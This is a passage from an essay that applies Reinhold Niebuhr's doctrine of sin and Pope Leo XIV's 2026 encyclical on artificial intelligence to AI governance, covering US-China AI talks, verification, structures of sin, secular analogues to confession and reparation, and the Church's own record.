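People who accept Niebuhr's view of sin have used it to support opposing policies. Hartman notes that supporters and opponents of America's wars in the Middle East both claimed him. Barack Obama called him a favourite philosopher, and John McCain discussed him in a book on decision-making. The neoconservative Michael Novak admired him, as does Andrew Bacevich, a prominent critic of American intervention. Chivvis uses him to argue for restraint, including towards China, while the editors of The Christian Century argue from his work for more international cooperation as a wise form of self-interest.

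Niebuhr's positions changed considerably. He was a pacifist for a time, then left the Socialist Party in 1940 and called for American action against the Nazis. Stirling (2020) describes how his theology in those years let Americans see war as tragic and still defend its responsible use. After the war he supported nuclear deterrence but wanted a promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. In the late 1950s he welcomed Henry Kissinger's proposal for limited wars with small nuclear weapons, but changed his mind when he learned that these weapons were as powerful as those dropped on Japan.

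Niebuhr's followers mostly disagree about whose pride is more dangerous at the moment, their own country's or its enemy's. The doctrine of sin implies only that both are proud, which doesn't settle the question. Disagreement among followers doesn't by itself discredit the doctrine, since economists who share a model also disagree about taxes, but economists can often narrow the gap by measuring something.

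### Niebuhr's approach applied to AI

*Comparing the Existential Threats*, a paper for the 2024 annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, applies Niebuhr's approach to AI. It treats nuclear weapons and AI as distinct dangers that both call for admitting human limits. It recommends ongoing dialogue, national and international cooperation, and ethical frameworks.

Hardly anyone would object to these recommendations, and they do not depend on Niebuhr. His thinking on the balance of power is more distinctive, but it can work against cooperation. A country that believes in balancing power and is behind in AI has a reason to catch up quickly, which gives the leading country a reason to go faster.

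The forecasts of 1945 are more useful for judging the talks between the United States and China. Axios reported that the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

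Niebuhr would probably have approved of such a modest dialogue. He wrote in 1949 that a government's height should match the strength of its materials, and the two sides have little trust to build with. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, explains that Niebuhr valued the veto in the UN Security Council because it let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and prevented action where they disagreed. The dialogue works in much the same way because either side can leave it.

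He would also have expected each government to propose limits that would hold the other back more. The Americans might want to freeze capabilities while they are ahead, and the Chinese might first want an end to restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. That would repeat the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko over who moves first. Waltz would expect the same quarrel without assuming pride. The two accounts would lead to different predictions if engineers found a reliable way for each country to confirm that the other was keeping its promises. Countries that were only afraid should then be much more willing to sign. If they were also proud, as Niebuhr thought, they would keep finding faults in the method.

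The record of nuclear inspection since 1957 is a better guide to inspection than Niebuhr. Inspectors succeeded where they could track a scarce material. Training the largest AI models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could perhaps count, but a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Checking AI would therefore be harder than checking plutonium, for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' character.

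Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, only after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The AI channel also followed accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. This fits Niebuhr's remark that people respond more to immediate troubles than to ultimate ones, and suggests that the channel will be easiest to keep open while both governments remember a recent scare.

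## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence

Niebuhr learned from Augustine that sin affects every ruler, and concluded that only power can check power. Pope Leo XIV, who belongs to the Augustinian order, also draws on Augustine but puts more hope in law, diplomacy and changes of heart. His first encyclical, or letter of Church teaching, is about AI: *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the conditions of industrial workers.

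*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) compares two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel had one language and one technology, and wanted to make a name for themselves. Nehemiah, a Jewish official of the king of Persia, returned to the ruins of Jerusalem and gave each family a section of the wall to rebuild. Leo wants people to share responsibility for building AI, as those families did for the wall.

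In the biblical story, several families repaired the stretch of wall in front of their own houses, so they had a selfish reason to do it well. Nehemiah also dealt with wrongdoing during the work, combining confession and reparation with a check on whether people kept their word. Poor families complained that richer Jews were taking their fields, and even their children, in payment of debts. Nehemiah confronted the lenders, admitted that he and his household had been lending too, and told everyone to give back the land and the interest. Once they agreed, he called in the priests and made the lenders swear to it.

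### Which proposals need the doctrine of sin

Leo XIV wants regulation that can curb the distorting effects of technological power, but he also asks about the "spiritual and cultural roots" of the changes. The table separates the claims that depend on the doctrine of sin from those a secular reader could accept.

| Claim in the encyclical | Does it need the doctrine of sin? | Nearest secular idea |
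|---|---|---|
| Technology takes on its makers' characteristics | No | Designs carry the interests of whoever pays for them |
| Structures of sin keep injustice going | Only for the claim that individuals remain guilty | Bad incentives and collective action problems |
| Systems that look neutral can hide bias | No | Bias in, bias out |
| AI needs independent oversight and a slower pace | No | Audit laws and proposals for a pause |
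| A few people should not decide what a "more moral AI" is | No, but it adds a reason | Democratic control |
| People must disarm AI | No | Arms control and limits on monopoly |
| The heart is corrupt but can convert | Yes | None that a government could adopt |
| Institutions have limited abuse | No | Constitutional checks |

Leo's claim about makers' characteristics resembles McKenzie's proposal that programmers transmit their depravity to machines, but it is easier to defend. Soto explains in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a newspaper column with the same title as the encyclical, that Leo does not consider technology neutral, because it reflects the intentions, interests and structures of the people who design and control it. A company's greed can therefore influence a product through decisions about what to build and whom to sell it to, even if no greed enters the code.

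The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument in 1980 without mentioning sin. His best example is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner didn't think that anyone had plotted against small farmers. Science and agribusiness had long reinforced each other, so the researchers worked on a problem that suited large farms. This explains how a machine can take on the character of an industry even if no one in it is especially wicked.

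Leo's warnings about hidden bias also do not depend on theology, as the hospital's cost label showed. Secular lawmakers share his concern, and the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias.

Oversight and a slower pace also have secular supporters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The usual argument for going slower is that people are finite and need time to find out what a new system does. The doctrine of sin adds the suspicion that developers will underestimate how much time they need, but research on self-serving bias supports the same suspicion.

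Leo's most interesting practical argument is that a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people decide what its morality is. A democrat would agree, however good those few were, because people should have a say in rules that affect them. Someone who believes that sin corrupts everyone would add that the few will tend to write rules that suit themselves.

These two reasons lead to different remedies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. This partly answers the democrat's concern, but is less of an answer for someone who thinks sin affects everyone, because a majority can also favour itself, for instance against foreigners or an unpopular religion. The sin-based argument therefore supports rights that a majority cannot vote away, and Leo devotes a section to the supreme value of human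 rights. A secular liberal would support the same rights, usually because of how majorities have behaved.

For Leo, "disarming" AI covers more than weapons. In a passage quoted in DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV’s defense of humanity*, he wants AI "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion, or death." He also objects to companies gathering the health data of poor countries, which gives them power over who gets medicines later, and to the hidden work of the people who label data and review disturbing material. A law against a "logic" is much harder to write than a weapons ban, which can specify the machines it covers. Laws on data, labour and competition can still deal with parts of such a logic.

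### Structures of sin

The term "structures of sin" became prominent in Catholic teaching through John Paul II's encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), which discussed why poor countries stayed poor while the two Cold War blocs competed. He named an all-consuming desire for profit and a thirst for power as typical causes. He argued that these structures always go back to the acts of individuals, who introduce them, consolidate them and make them hard to remove.

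John Paul II was partly arguing against people who blamed only "the system." In the earlier *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984), he wrote that social sin is the accumulation of many personal sins, and listed the people responsible. They include those who cause or exploit an evil, those who could limit it but fail to do so out of laziness, fear or indifference, and those who take refuge in the supposed impossibility of changing the world.

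An economist would describe many of the same situations as a bad equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. The farmers who bought the tomato harvester may have been in one, since a farmer who refused it would have lost business to a neighbour. The economist can explain this without saying that anyone did wrong, but John Paul II holds that some of the people involved did, and that they should at least try to find others who would change with them.

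Economists usually address their advice to those who can change the rules, such as governments, whereas John Paul II also addresses the people who are stuck with them. On his account, an employee who thinks their company is in an unavoidable race would have duties even if no new law came, such as supporting a treaty or refusing to exaggerate how reckless the rivals are.

But his remark about impossibility depends largely on the word "supposed." Anthropic's argument against pausing alone could be an excuse, or it could be true. The doctrine gives us a reason to examine such arguments closely when they come from the people who would have to stop, but we cannot use it to determine which arguments are wrong.

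Not every harmful structure begins with a sin in the ordinary sense, and the hospital's cost label probably did not. Calling the label part of a structure of sin may be historically accurate, but analysts learn nothing more specific from it than Mayson's advice to be careful about what they predict.

### Confession, examination of conscience and reparation

The encyclical's most distinctive remedy is conversion, a change of heart that Christians believe depends on God's help. No regulator could require it, and converted developers would still have to close the loopholes in how they score their systems. But Catholics also have practices meant to bring about conversion and to follow from it, and these are easier to compare with secular practices.

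Confession has a secular counterpart in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty, provided the mistake did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA keeps the person's identity secret, just as a priest must keep a confession secret, and this makes people more willing to admit faults.

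The aviation scheme excludes deliberate violations, whereas Catholics are required to confess serious sins that they committed knowingly and freely. In the terms used earlier, the scheme covers failures that come from finitude but not those that come from sin. Secular institutions have good reason for the exclusion, since people might break rules on purpose if reporting it could cancel the penalty. The Church handles this problem by requiring sorrow and "satisfaction", which includes repairing the harm where possible. An AI company that wanted its staff to admit to deliberately skewing a safety result would probably need to borrow from both, for example by combining confidentiality for the person with a duty to correct the result.

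Neither scheme works for people who have deceived themselves, because they think they have nothing to confess. Examination of conscience is meant to help with this self-deception. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, described a version in his *Spiritual Exercises* (1548) that resembles data collection. A person picks one fault, counts twice a day how often they committed it, marks each lapse on a chart, and compares one day and one week with the next.

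Listing specific faults may work better than admitting fault in general. In the lawsuit experiments, students gained more from listing the weaknesses in their own case than from hearing about self-serving bias. A laboratory could similarly record each time it overruled a safety warning, the reason it gave, and whether the decision brought a release forward. If 18 of 20 such decisions in a year brought releases forward, the pattern would be hard to explain away, even if each decision had a plausible reason. The laboratory would still have to keep the record honestly, so an outsider should check a sample.

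Reparation matters most where nobody is likely to discover the harm. Suppose a company's system has wrongly cost 50,000 people $200 each, or $10 million in total, and only one such harm in five comes to light. If courts make companies pay full compensation when they are caught, a selfish company will keep quiet, because it expects to pay only $2 million. Economists would recommend improving detection or raising the payment to $50 million to make up for the undetected cases. Someone who practises reparation owes the $10 million whether or not anyone finds out.

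The doctrine of sin recommends voluntary reparation but also predicts that few people will offer it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long repayment can take without pressure. From 2015 the government used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The calculations spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people who had worked for only part of it appeared to have been overpaid. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law, but the government stopped relying on it only in late 2019, while facing legal challenges. By then it had unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people, which it agreed to refund.

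The middle form of universal corruption predicts the delay, but an economist would have expected it too, because the department had a budget saving to protect. The repayment came from litigation, without any theology. Still, the case supports one piece of Catholic advice, that correcting a fault for the future is not enough. In AI, people usually regard a fault as fixed once the next version works. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer helped design a better label, but this did nothing for patients whom the old one had already passed over.

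### Two loves and two kinds of realism

Leo XIV ends his third chapter, on technology and power, with a section called "Two cities and two loves". The phrase comes from Augustine's *City of God*, which traces the earthly city to love of self carried as far as contempt for God, and the heavenly city to love of God carried as far as contempt for self. Augustine also held that the two cities remain mixed until the Last Judgement, so nobody can tell for certain who belongs to which, and that some members of the Church belong to the earthly one.

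AI companies often argue that the technology will be safer if careful people like themselves develop it first. If Augustine is right about this mixing, no company can be sure that it is the careful one, and outsiders cannot simply identify the good developers and leave them alone.

Leo's view of universal corruption is close to the middle form, not the strong one. He writes about the corruption of the heart, but also about the possibility of conversion, and he points out that institutions have limited abuse in the past. Nuclear inspection and the audits in Gujarat support the last point. He is more optimistic about individuals than Niebuhr was about groups.

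In the fifth chapter, on war and power, Leo distinguishes "a supposed political realism" from "a healthy realism". He lists the supposed realism as a feature of a culture of power, along with the normalisation of war and force without limits. He associates healthy realism with dialogue, diplomacy and cooperation between many states. Niebuhr, who also called himself a realist, would have agreed that contempt for negotiation is unrealistic, but he relied on a balance of armed force, which Leo regards with much more suspicion. Both men read Augustine, so the doctrine of sin does not settle their disagreement, just as it did not settle the arguments among Niebuhr's followers.

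*From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas* (Bazela, 2026) reads the encyclical as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and people can only adapt. The doctrine of sin gives a reason to be wary of this belief, which conveniently excuses the people developing the technology. But the belief could still be correct in a given case. A prediction that a country will build a dangerous system no matter what its rivals do may be true even if the person making it benefits from it, so it has to be checked against the evidence on past arms races and treaties.

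### Objections to the encyclical

Soto complains that Leo asks for regulation, transparency and shared responsibility without explaining how to achieve them when the technology changes so quickly. The objection is fair when applied to the encyclical's passages on oversight. In Gujarat, independent auditing failed or succeeded depending on who chose and paid the auditors, and a call for independence doesn't specify who should do either.

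A defender of the encyclical could answer that Leo XIII did not set a minimum wage in *Rerum Novarum* either. He wrote that wages should be enough to support a frugal worker, and left the figure to others. Leo XIV is also specific in places. He wants age limits for digital services, and he wants companies to be accountable so that families do not bear the whole burden of control.

In DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV’s defense of humanity*, a researcher who supports the encyclical goes further, recommending global regulation based on human rights and a new United Nations agency, the International Data-Based Systems Agency, to enforce it. The researcher says that Pope Francis backed the idea. The proposal fits Leo's repeated calls for global rules but is harder to reconcile with the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves.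 The agency would be compatible with subsidiarity if it handled only what individual countries cannot, such as a race between them. Someone who believes that sin corrupts everyone would also want to know who could overrule the agency. Neither the encyclical nor the researcher answers that question.

Soto also worries that Leo's caution undervalues the benefits of AI. Leo does call AI a valuable tool, but a slower pace has drawbacks that the doctrine of sin gives no way to weigh. If a new system would help doctors find a disease earlier, a year's delay harms patients, whether pride or caution caused it. A regulator would have to compare the likely numbers of patients helped and harmed.

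Soto summarises the encyclical's central point as the claim that the problem with AI is human and not technological. Secular critics could object most strongly to this diagnosis, because many AI failures are both. Sometimes, as with the hospital program, the technology is the easier part to repair. A company that took the claim as permission to neglect its software would do worse than one unfamiliar with the doctrine of sin. Leo also asks for regulation and oversight, so the objection applies more to a careless reading than to the encyclical itself.

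### The Church as its own test case

If sin affects every critic, it also affects the pope. Leo accepts this to some extent. He ends his chapter on the Church's social principles with "An examen for the Church", an examination of its own conduct, and he makes an admission about the Church's record on slavery.

That record fits the middle form of universal corruption well. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to conquer non-Christians and reduce them to perpetual servitude. Later popes condemned particular kinds of enslavement, and Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839. Leo XIII wrote against slavery in 1888, days before Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. He praised earlier popes for opposing slavery but did not mention what Nicholas had allowed. His account was selective in the Church's favour, even though he sincerely condemned slavery.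 In this case the Church, despite teaching the doctrine of sin, was no quicker than many secular institutions to recognise its own sin.

Sexual abuse by clergy is a harder test of the Church's remedies, because Catholic priests have more practice than most people in confession and examination of conscience. Victims, journalists and courts did most to expose the abuse, which these practices had not brought to light. Meanwhile, many bishops moved accused priests from parish to parish.

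The French bishops and religious orders set up a commission in 2018 under Jean-Marc Sauvé, a retired senior judge. Its 2021 report estimated, from a survey of about 28,000 people, that clergy and members of religious orders had abused some 216,000 minors since 1950. Some Catholic scholars disputed the method, but the commission was clearly willing to criticize the Church, and it recommended that the secrecy of confession should not excuse priests from reporting the abuse of children.

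The Church paid the commission's expenses, as Gujarat's plants paid their auditors, but the commission was more independent. Sauvé chose the members, who worked without pay and did not need the bishops to hire them again. The bishops later set up a separate body to decide on reparation, with payments of up to €60,000 per victim, so the institution at fault did not decide what it owed. Money from the inspected party need not corrupt an inspection if that party cannot choose the inspectors one by one, reward them later or bury the result. The Church reached this arrangement only after decades of scandal, and no doctrine made it do so earlier.

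The launch of the encyclical raised the same question about the Church's incentives. Olah spoke on the panel, and the encyclical's criticisms apply to his company. Another panel member reports in DT Next's *The story of Pope Leo’s ‘landmark’ text on AI technology* that some people welcomed his participation as serious engagement, while others saw a risk of corporate capture. The panel member says the Vatican was not worried about its lack of neutrality because it states its position openly and does not think the technology industry is neutral either.

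This reply is honest, but it relies on disclosure, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that people don't discount enough for a declared interest. It also covers only the interests the Vatican knows it has. The Church has long spoken for the poor, but it also gains attention and influence when a famous company listens to its advice, and the company gains a reputation for moral seriousness.

Every critic probably has interests, but one whose interests differ from the laboratories' can still be useful. The Church doesn't sell language models, so it has little reason to hurry a release or play down the treatment of data workers, and it can be a good check on the laboratories in these matters. But the Church and the laboratories both get more attention if the public believes that AI is the most important event of the age, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seems. A trade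 union or a sceptical engineer would be a better check on that claim. As a check on the Church's own conduct, Leo's examen would be more convincing if outsiders wrote the questions.
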